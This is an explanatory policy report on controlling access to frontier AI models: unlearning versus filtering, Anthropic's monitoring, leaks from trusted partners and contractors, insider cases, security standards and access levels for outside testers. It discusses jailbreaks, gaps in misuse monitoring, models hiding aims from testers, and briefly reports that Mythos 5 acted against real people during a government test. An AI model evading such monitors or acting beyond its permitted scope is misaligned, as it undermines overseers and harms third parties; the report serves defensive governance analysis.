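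The main alternative to filtering is unlearning, in which the developer adjusts a finished model to remove knowledge. Unlearning takes little compute, but a small amount of further training can bring the knowledge back. Knowledge removed with GRAM was much harder to recover this way. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on the removed knowledge fell further behind as the models grew, while the drop in performance on everything else stayed small. With five combinations of fields to support, GRAM took a fifth as much training compute as filtering.

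There are good reasons to doubt that the method is ready for a model like Mythos. The largest model tested was only about three times the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The attacker in the recovery tests had about half a million tokens (short pieces of text) to train on, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly restore the knowledge, even in a filtered model. Predicting text about cybersecurity is also very different from breaking into a network.

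A more basic problem is that dangerous abilities may come from general science and reasoning rather than specialised texts. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models through biological reasoning, even though Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. If a model gets such skills from general knowledge and reasoning, no single module contains them. The same is probably true of exploit writing, because it draws on ordinary programming, which the public version has to keep.

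The three designs fail in different ways:

| Design | Where the versions differ | What a jailbreak of the public version could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos | Classifiers around one set of weights | Everything the trusted version can do |
| Specialist model | Weights, after further training | What the general model knows but refuses to reveal |
| GRAM | Modules switched on or off | Abilities that never depended on the missing modules |

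GRAM could eventually work well alongside classifiers, especially in virology, where some of the dangerous knowledge is specialised. For now, Anthropic's public version depends on the classifiers.

### How Anthropic monitors trusted users

Once the developer relaxes the classifiers, it relies on noticing misuse afterwards. Anthropic explained in 2025 how slower monitoring complements classifiers. A monitor that examines stored conversations makes better judgments than a classifier, which has to decide while the user waits, because the monitor can take longer and use more computation. But it can't block the answers it examines, because users have already received them.

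To support monitoring, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included traffic that came through other companies' clouds. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Many businesses had previously used Claude under zero data retention, meaning Anthropic stored none of their requests.

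Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains the change by noting that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts. Each piece may look innocent, so software that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. Stolen logins are also hard to spot without a history of how the real owner behaves.

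The 30-day retention period applies to both Fable and Mythos. When Anthropic relaxes the classifiers for a vetted user, it doesn't compensate by keeping that user's data longer. If an insider spread an attack over six months, Anthropic would have only the most recent 30 days on record at any time, unless an earlier flag had led someone to investigate.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Banks, hospitals and law firms struggled to accept even 30 days of storage. Many of them handle information that only certain people may see, and letting another outside company store it means changing contracts and notifying clients. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautioned that these customers were large buyers who had chosen to take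 part, not a representative sample of the market.

Under this system, a customer can keep its records in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen logins. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so Anthropic's employees don't have to review anything.

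For some kinds of misuse, oversight by the partner could work better than review by Anthropic. A bank knows which of its engineers are supposed to be testing the payment system this week and can ask one of them what happened, whereas Anthropic would have only the text of the conversation. The bank can also disable a stolen login on all its systems at once.

The arrangement works much less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. A shell company that had passed the vetting would receive the warnings about its own misuse. Even an honest company might prefer to deal with a corrupt employee quietly, and the announcement doesn't mention any duty to tell Anthropic what an investigation found. If a customer hides or overlooks half of its cases, Anthropic will count only half of that customer's misuse, and any claim about the safety of trusted users based on that count will be too optimistic.

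Anthropic may also find it harder to see patterns across customers, like the ones that revealed the distillation campaigns. If an attacker used logins stolen from five companies, the evidence would be split among those companies' storage. Anthropic still operates the detection software, so it could combine the warnings without seeing the conversations, if its customers agree.

The harm from a stolen login also depends heavily on how soon someone disables it. With these safeguards, much of the delay depends on how quickly the customer's staff respond to a warning, and a small penetration-testing firm probably doesn't have people on duty all night as a large bank does.

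The system wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it, and the company planned to introduce it in phases. Anthropic says that until the system is available, some members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero data retention can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2. These security teams have the company's strongest model with relaxed cyber safeguards, and Anthropic stores no record of what they do with it. They may well be among its most reliable customers, but if one of them had a malicious employee, Anthropic would have no stored activity to examine in its slower monitoring.

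### What a test of one version shows about the other

Evidence about the model itself carries over well between Fable and Mythos. Mythos 5.1 wrote 245 exploits in 250 trials, which shows roughly what an attacker could get from Fable 5.1 with a universal jailbreak. Tests of trained refusals carry over too, although instructions the developer adds to every conversation can change the results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions the company uses on its website.

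Evidence about misuse hardly carries over between the two versions. The testers who spent 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 faced classifiers that vetted security teams don't face, so their failure isn't evidence about whether an engineer at one of those teams will sell an exploit. A year of honest work by 200 organisations also doesn't measure how well Fable's classifiers resist attack, because those organisations used a version without the cyber classifiers and had no reason to attack it. In the formula for expected harm, tests of the public version mainly help estimate s, while the record of trusted users mainly helps estimate m, the chance that a user is malicious, and ℓ, the chance that access leaks.

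Anthropic could make the partners' record somewhat more informative by running Fable's classifiers on Mythos traffic without letting them block anything. It would then know how many and what kinds of legitimate expert requests the public version turns away. But honest experts rarely disguise their requests, so the company would still need red teams to measure how often disguised requests get through.

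## How access leaks from trusted organisations

The damage from a leak depends first on what gets out. A developer can cancel a stolen login, but it can't retrieve copied weights or dangerous outputs. A leaked exploit loses most of its value once people fix the flaw, but outputs that a rival uses for distillation don't lose their value that way.

It also matters who causes the leak. An outside thief may steal a partner's login, or an employee may abuse a login that the partner properly issued. A supplier to the developer or the partner may have access that nobody accounted for. Sometimes the partner itself breaks its promise, by choice or because its government orders it to.

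### Outsiders in Mythos Preview

The best-known leak came through a supplier. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model since launch day. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is strong evidence that outsiders were using the model. The explanation of how they got in and what they wanted depends much more on the unnamed source.

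By that account, a member of the group worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The group combined this person's access with information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up, and worked out where Anthropic hosted the model. The members collected information about unreleased AI models and said they were curious. They used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* added that, according to Bloomberg, the breach may also have exposed other Anthropic models.

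Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had no indication that the activity went beyond that supplier. A week later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, cited reports that three people had got in. It added that Anthropic had revoked their access and reported no other access concerns.

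In August, Anthropic published its second risk report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models, which probably describes the outcome of the inquiry. According to the summary in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic confirmed in April, after a tip from outside the company, that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview.

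| | Bloomberg's account, April | Anthropic's statements, April | Anthropic's risk report, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got in | A handful of forum members, one of them a contractor | No number given | A few contractors |
| Route | The contractor's access and leaked information | A supplier's environment, under investigation | An API key obtained through a flaw |
| Duration | From launch day until at least the time of the report | Not stated | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview |
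| Use | Simple tasks, no security work | No sign of activity beyond the supplier | Work outside the contractors' assignments |
| End | Access still open | Access revoked by 28 April | Contained within 90 minutes of the tip |

This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since the dates, the supplier and the outside tip all match. But Anthropic's report, as The Next Web describes it, doesn't link the two, and it involves several contractors with a key, while Bloomberg described one contractor with friends on a forum. Anthropic found that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

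Anthropic's ninety-minute response was very fast, but it came only after somebody told the company about the access, which it had not noticed itself. In the worked example, two weeks of open access made the partner programme about twice as risky as a public version whose safeguards stop 99% of attempts. The April leak seems to have reached far fewer people than that example assumes, and they apparently wanted only to try a new model. But Anthropic hadn't chosen them for their harmless intentions. They also had a less restricted configuration than the public would later get, because the contractors' route to Mythos Preview had no classifiers to block dangerous biology requests.

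David Lindner argued in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that if a random forum could get in, China already had. That is possible, because a state's hackers would hide their access rather than demonstrate it to a journalist, but nobody has published evidence of it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary criminals, but it is much weaker evidence against access by a careful intelligence service, given that Anthropic missed a few hobbyists for two weeks.

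### The contractors nobody counted as partners

The August risk report also described a much larger group with loosened safeguards. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside firms, had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people talk to a model and judge its answers to help train it. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging of flagged requests on these platforms. Anthropic conceded that many of the firms could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

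These people produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search them, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This review is valuable because evidence about trusted users rarely includes how many people it covers. If none of 50,000 people misused the model, the true share of misusers is probably below about 1 in 17,000 (95% confidence). The rate could still be several times the 1 in 100,000 that the worked example assumed for partners.

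However, the review could have missed misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these firms, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Red-teamers ask dangerous questions as part of their work, so misuse would be hardest to recognise in their conversations, most of which staff didn't read. Even if the 30 conversations sampled out of 378 were all clean, about 35 of the rest could have involved misuse. Most contractors presumably also didn't know that the classifiers were off, so they had little reason to try to misuse the model.

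The main lesson for comparing partners with the public is that N, the number of users, can include many people who aren't partners' employees. A developer that counted only employees would have left out a group five times the size of the 10,000 partner users in the worked example.

### Stolen logins become a business

A stolen login can also give access to many people besides the thief. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which had broken into its Azure OpenAI Service, a cloud service that businesses use to access OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that the group collected customers' login details exposed in public sources, altered the services' capabilities, and resold access with instructions for making prohibited content. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants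 generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

Some members of Storm-2139 created the tools, others ran the service and sold access at different prices, and the customers made the images. An informant claimed in an e-mail to Microsoft's lawyers that a single relay service had more than 3,500 users. The informant had a grudge, so the number may be wrong, but even a tenth of it would be a lot of people using keys stolen from a few companies.

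Microsoft got a court order and seized a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. It had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. After the seizure, members of the group began to blame one another, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Of the seven customers in the amended complaint, three had apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules.

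The companies whose keys Storm-2139 stole were ordinary customers, and the harm was much less than a stolen exploit could do. But the case makes it more plausible that a bad leak could put a model within reach of many of the public's malicious users at once, as the worked example assumes, because a reseller has a strong incentive to find them. Trusted access would also sell for more than ordinary access, because the buyer wouldn't need to get round as many safeguards.

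Attackers have also used compromised accounts or API keys against the customer's own systems, data or staff, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests, which it can't do for the security teams that have kept zero data retention for Mythos.

Developers that ask their partners for strict security have the same trouble with outside software as those partners do. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, October 2026) covered a report that AI agents had reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Those systems are not the servers that hold the model weights.

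### A model that a customer's employee gave away

The clearest case of a trusted customer leaking a model's weights happened in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and testers noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model, which Mistral had trained on top of Meta's Llama 2 and had shared fairly freely.

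The leak did Mistral little harm because the company had better models by then. Mistral did not try very hard to get Miqu taken down, and thousands of people already had copies anyway. A watermark can help a developer trace a leaked file to a customer, which may deter the next employee from leaking, but it can't remove the copies people already have. Meta could not undo the leak of LLaMA either, which happened a year earlier, after Meta had shared the model with researchers.

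Most Glasswing partners could not repeat this leak because Anthropic never sent them the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are a partial exception because they offer the model through their own clouds, so the security of the weights depends partly on them. An employee at any other partner could at worst pass on a login or the model's answers.

### Security professionals who changed sides

Experienced security professionals are the most likely to pass a security programme's vetting. A few recent criminal cases show how some of them come to break the law.

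Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its close allies. He had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he took at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, which promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The department put the company's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

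When Trenchant began to suspect a leak, it put Williams in charge of the investigation, as TechCrunch reported from court documents. The firm dismissed another employee, and Williams kept selling. The same could happen under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, because customers investigate warnings about their own staff.

Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin helped companies recover from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, and Martin negotiated with attackers for another firm, DigitalMint. In December 2025 both pleaded guilty to taking part in ransomware attacks themselves. Prosecutors described five American victims in 2023 and said that one, a medical device maker, paid about $1.27 million. They said a third conspirator also worked at DigitalMint. Goldberg told the FBI he had wanted to get out of debt.

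The charges do not allege that these men leaked anything their employers had entrusted to them. In the formula for expected harm, they belong to m, the share of users who intend harm, whereas Williams belongs to ℓ, the chance of a leak. But if their firms had held trusted access, all three could have asked a model for attack tools and given their jobs as the reason.

In November 2025 CrowdStrike, a security company that later became a Glasswing launch partner, confirmed it had fired an employee for sharing pictures of his screen with outsiders. A hacking group had posted the pictures online and claimed it had agreed to pay him $25,000. CrowdStrike said the hackers never got into its systems, and it referred the case to the police. An employee can just as easily photograph an exploit on a screen, and login controls would not detect it.

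Some insiders are hired under false identities. North Korea places technology workers in foreign companies this way, mainly to earn money. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years for helping such workers hold jobs at 309 American companies. A year earlier KnowBe4, a firm that trains other companies' staff in security, had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, and a background check found no problems because he was using a real American's identity. His company laptop began loading malware soon after he received it, and KnowBe4 cut it off within half an hour.

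### Why these cases give no rate

These cases can't give a reliable estimate of how often insiders defect, because they don't come with a count of the people who could have done so. The five security professionals here (Williams, the three conspirators in the ransomware case and the CrowdStrike employee) amount to 1.25 known defectors a year over the four years from 2022 to 2025. ISC2, a professional association, estimated in 2024 that 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide. If that whole workforce were the denominator, the rate would be about 1 in 4.4 million a year, and the leak formula would give 10,000 partner employees a 0.2% chance of at least one defector a year.

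But most of those 5.5 million people never handle anything as valuable as an exploit. Suppose only 10,000 people have jobs as sensitive as these five had. The rate becomes 1 in 8,000, and the chance of at least one defector among 10,000 partner employees rises to 71%. Both calculations use the same five cases, and nobody knows which denominator is more accurate.

We also don't know how many trusted professionals have abused their positions, because courts and companies report only the people they catch. Williams sold exploits for three years before he was caught. The list also covers only the best-known cases. It shows that experienced, vetted professionals do sometimes sell what they have or attack the people they are supposed to protect, but a developer can't work out from it whether to expect this every year or once in a century.

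*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests how developers could supply part of the missing figure. AI companies would report how many people have each level of access to internal models, along with records of security violations and statistics from their insider-risk programmes. With several years of such data, a regulator could divide the number of violations by the number of people with access. The paper recommends submitting the data confidentially, because a public description of the defences would help a dishonest employee. The proposal covers only developers' own staff and contractors, so it would have to be extended to partners.

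### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

The closest precedent for Project Glasswing is probably the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Since 2008, Microsoft has given vetted security firms technical details of flaws in its software shortly before it publishes the fixes. The firms use the time to prepare their products to block attacks. As with Glasswing, the purpose is to give defenders a head start, and the same information would help an attacker.

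Microsoft has confirmed one leak. In 2012, code for attacking a flaw in Windows' remote login feature appeared online around the time of the fix, and it contained material Microsoft had sent to MAPP members. Microsoft traced the leak to a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, and expelled it for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

Two later cases are less clear. In 2021 hackers attacked Microsoft Exchange e-mail servers on a large scale just before Microsoft released a fix, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was investigating whether a partner had leaked the details. Microsoft never published a conclusion. In July 2025 attackers broke into more than 400 organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro, a MAPP member, said Microsoft had notified members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July.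 Microsoft saw the first attacks on 7 July, a day before it released its first fixes. The timing is suspicious, but a researcher had already demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, and others could have found the flaws independently.

In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft, without waiting for proof of a leak, had stopped sending sample attack code to firms in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, which include China. These firms now get a general written description when the fix is released, rather than earlier. This reduces what a leak could contain and removes most of the time in which it would be useful. Chinese rules from 2021 give companies 48 hours to report a flaw to the authorities, so an honest Chinese member could be legally obliged to pass on what Microsoft sent, however carefully its employees had been vetted.

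MAPP's membership figures also allow a rough estimate of the risk that a partner leaks. The Wall Street Journal put membership in 2021 at about 80 firms. If that was typical, MAPP had about 1,360 firm-years of membership between 2008 and 2025. One confirmed leak in that time implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,360 per firm. If the cases of 2021 and 2025 were also leaks, by one firm each, the risk is about 1 in 450. For a programme with 200 partners, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be 14% on the first figure and 36% on the second.

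These are the best available estimates of p, the chance that one partner leaks in a year, and they are well below the 1% used to illustrate the leak formula. They are probably too low, because Microsoft might never have noticed a member that quietly passed details to one government. Glasswing partners also have a tool that keeps producing new details, while MAPP members received a fixed set that went out of date within days or weeks. The Next Web reports that Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, and each is dangerous until someone repairs it.

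### Which defences would have worked

Anthropic requires short-lived API keys, limits the number of users in its upper tiers, and asks red teams to attest to background checks. Another measure, common in government security work, is to require at least two people for any sensitive operation. The table gives a judgment of how much each measure would have helped in the cases above.

| Case | What escaped | Fewer users | Background checks | Short-lived keys | Two-person approval |
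|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview contractors | Access | Somewhat | Little | Somewhat | Little |
| Storm-2139 | Access | Little | None | A lot | Little |
| Mistral | Weights | Somewhat | Little | None | A lot |
| Trenchant | Exploits | Little | Little | None | A lot |
| CrowdStrike | Pictures of a screen | Somewhat | Little | None | Little |
| North Korean workers | Access to company systems | Somewhat | Little, with a stolen identity | Little | Somewhat |

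User caps lower the chance of a leak, but probably by less than the leak formula implies. An organisation that has to shorten its user list will keep the people with the most responsibility, so a general manager like Williams would be among the last removed. A cap also doesn't limit access for people nobody counts as users, such as the workers on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

Background checks have the worst record in these cases. Williams had made a career in intelligence, and Goldberg and Martin held responsible jobs at firms whose business depended on trust. A check looks for past offences, and these men had no known ones when they were hired. Employers could also check for debt, as governments do when they grant security clearances, but most people in debt don't commit extortion. For the North Korean workers, an in-person interview would have been more useful than a records search,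 because the records belonged to somebody else.

Short-lived keys work well against theft. Storm-2139 collected keys that customers had left exposed, and a key that lasts only seven days will often expire before anyone finds it. If a thief gets one at a random point in its life, it works for 3.5 more days on average. In the worked example, that reduces the yearly harm from leaks from 1.9 successful attacks, with a two-week delay, to about 0.5. The partners' version is then slightly safer than the public one with 99% protection. Short-lived keys do almost nothing to stop employees, who can ask for the next key.

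Two-person approval would have made it much harder for Williams to remove exploits alone. It suits rare and serious actions, such as copying weights or taking a finished exploit off a secure system, but a security team that sends a model thousands of requests a day can't have a colleague approve each one. The measure also assumes that one person being corrupt doesn't make the other more likely to be. If 1 in 10,000 employees is corrupt and approvers are assigned at random, the chance that both people are corrupt is 1 in 100 million. But the conspirators in the ransomware case found each other, and two of them worked at the same firm.

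None of these four measures addresses the weakness in the Mythos Preview case, which was that Anthropic took so long to notice. Better detection at suppliers would probably have helped more than any of them.

### Security standards that stop at the developer

The most detailed standards for protecting AI models come from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professionals who go after easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, level 4 the routine operations of leading states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. The report recommended keeping the weights on a few closely controlled systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them.

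Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have started to turn the fifth level into requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They drafted the standard with security staff from AI companies, and the group behind it wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The standard is designed to resist an attacker with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. A developer would keep its most important models on a network with no outside connections. It would store the weights in enclosures whose links to the rest of that network are physically too slow for anyone to copy the weights out.

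To guard against insider threats, the draft sorts staff into five levels, with basic checks at the bottom and verified interviews with the person and their references at the top. Two people must authorise critical operations on protected models, and anyone below the top level needs an escort to enter the most secure areas. However, Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough at this level, and list government involvement as an open question. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*. Their agenda includes vetting for people with sensitive AI access, but not among the ten areas that scored highest for importance.

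Both standards are voluntary and written for developers. The SL5 draft protects assets "held by the frontier AI labs". These include a model's outputs, because a rival could use them for distillation. Developers following the draft would also pass security requirements down to their suppliers' subcontractors, which could have helped with the data-labelling firms. But a bank that uses Mythos to search its own code is a customer, and neither standard gives much guidance on what the bank should do with the results.

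The highest security level also conflicts with outside access, because a model on a network with no outside connections can't serve 200 partners over the internet. A developer could keep one copy of the weights at that level and serve customers from another, but then a thief would target the less protected copy. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to use their most protected models internally, for AI research. For a model like Mythos, which is meant for other organisations' security teams, the fifth level looks out of reach, and the third or fourth would be a more realistic aim.

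Partners' obligations therefore come almost entirely from their contracts with the developer, which has to trust them to meet some of these obligations, such as background checks. The law adds little. Delaney and colleagues note that California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law counts unauthorised access to weights as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. The Mythos Preview contractors took no weights and apparently hurt nobody, so the rule probably didn't require Anthropic or the contractors' employers to report them.

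## Access for outside researchers and testers

While partners use a model for their own work, outside researchers study the model itself, often by trying to make it misbehave. A developer's ordinary terms of use usually forbid this. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined seven developers' rules and found that they prohibited research into most sensitive flaws, including jailbreaks. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarised existing works.

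Even researchers who keep their accounts can learn only a limited amount from the public version. A refusal to help with a dangerous virus shows that a safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have given useful help. To find that out, a tester needs a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, with the classifiers switched off. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic used such a version of Mythos Preview in a virology trial and compared its users with people who had an older model or no assistance. Researchers also need high usage limits, because rare failures appear only in large samples, and a version that stays available long enough for others to repeat the test.

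### What each level of access reveals

The usual names for the levels of access come from software testing:

| Level | What the researcher can do | What this helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with safeguards off | Obvious dangerous abilities, some jailbreaks |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal readings, such as the probability of each possible next word | Rare behaviour, more exact estimates of ability |
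| White-box | See and change everything inside the model, and train it further | Dormant abilities, signs of deception, weaknesses that questions alone would miss |

Papers differ on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts further training (fine-tuning) as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes simpler forms of fine-tuning as grey-box access.

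Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, but millions of public users could see it often. A grey-box tester can calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its words, without waiting for it to appear.

White-box access lets testers search in a more directed way. Gradients show how a small change to the input would affect the output, so a tester can move towards a harmful answer step by step instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. If a little fine-tuning makes a model good at planning attacks, the model probably had most of the skill already.

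The case for giving outside testers access to a model's internals is strongest when the worry is that the model conceals its aims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a model that hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. Suppose a tester starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden aim. If the model would pass the black-box tests either way, a clean result leaves the suspicion at 10%. If the tester also has an internal detector that catches 95% of models with a hidden aim and falsely flags 1% of models without one, a clean result from the detector lowers the suspicion to about 0.6%.

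Those rates are more plausible than they look. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple detectors that read a model's activations caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers, with a 1% false alarm rate. But the study tested individual answers in prepared scenarios, and a hidden aim in a new model might produce quite different activations. Seth and Sankarapu also say that methods for reading a model's internals aren't yet mature enough to settle such questions on their own.

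*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box tests as the minimum for any audit because their results reflect how the system would behave in practice. For example, testing a public chatbot as people use it may reveal more about whether it discriminates against some of its users than studying its weights would.

Testers also need documents and time. Access to training data, code and internal test results, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, helps testers decide where to look. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5. With so little time, testers mostly reuse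 existing tests and can't repeat the ones that fail.

### The LLaMA leak

The simplest way to give researchers white-box access is to send them the weights, as Meta did in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta reviewed each application from universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories, and allowed only non-commercial research. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but they had already spread widely, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller models on laptops.

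This could happen even if each applicant was unlikely to leak the weights. If Meta had sent them to 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing them on, the leak formula gives a 63% chance that at least one would have done so.

In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, warned Meta that the leak of its Llama model could lead to fraud, malware and harassment. Nobody seems to have publicly traced a serious attack to the leaked copies. In the best-known worrying case, Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model to gather and process intelligence. By then Meta had published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, so the researchers could have obtained a similar model without the leak.

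This record is only mildly reassuring. A fraudulent e-mail doesn't reveal which model wrote it, so some harm could have gone untraced. LLaMA was also far less capable than today's models, and a leak of Mythos would give attackers a working tool for breaking into computers.

### The Sora protest

OpenAI gave several hundred artists early access to Sora, its video generator, but kept the model on its own servers. In November 2024 some of them set up a public web page that let anyone make videos through their access. They complained that a very valuable company was using them as unpaid testers and for publicity, and that they needed OpenAI's approval before sharing what they made. OpenAI suspended the early access programme within about three hours. It released Sora to paying customers two weeks later.

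These testers acted on a grievance about how OpenAI treated them. A background check would be unlikely to have identified them, because they weren't criminals or spies. A developer can reduce the risk of testers acting on such grievances by paying them and letting them publish.

The two cases differ mainly in whether the developer could withdraw access afterwards. Meta could not recover the copies it had handed over, but OpenAI had granted only supervised use and could cut the public off from the tool, though people kept any videos they had made. With the worked example's figures, a bad leak would produce about 0.03 successful attacks if it lasted three hours and 100 if it lasted all year.

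### Studying a model without taking it away

Researchers can get most of the benefits of white-box access without having a copy of the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run whatever processes they like on a model but can't copy its parameters. For example, a researcher could send the developer's server a program that checks the model's activations for signs of deception, and receive the results.

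The developer can log what each tester does, restrict testers to the parts they need, and set accounts to expire. For the most sensitive work, it can bring the researchers to a secure room on its premises. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use such measures with auditors. These measures take staff time, however, and some of the technical tools for private access are still cumbersome. A determined tester may also learn too much from the results, since even the word probabilities that grey-box testers see can reveal a model's size and design.

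Secure environments must also protect the outside world from the model being tested. After Mythos 5 acted against real people during a UK government test in July 2026, the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, then resumed most of its work around the start of October.

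### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

Many researchers only want to test the public version of a model without being sued or losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who test in good faith, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend these researchers' accounts, or at least to restore them after a fair appeal.

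The legal promise adds little safety risk, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards and an attacker who broke the rules would get no protection. It would cover only civil claims, so governments would have to address criminal liability. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for conventional security research but reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

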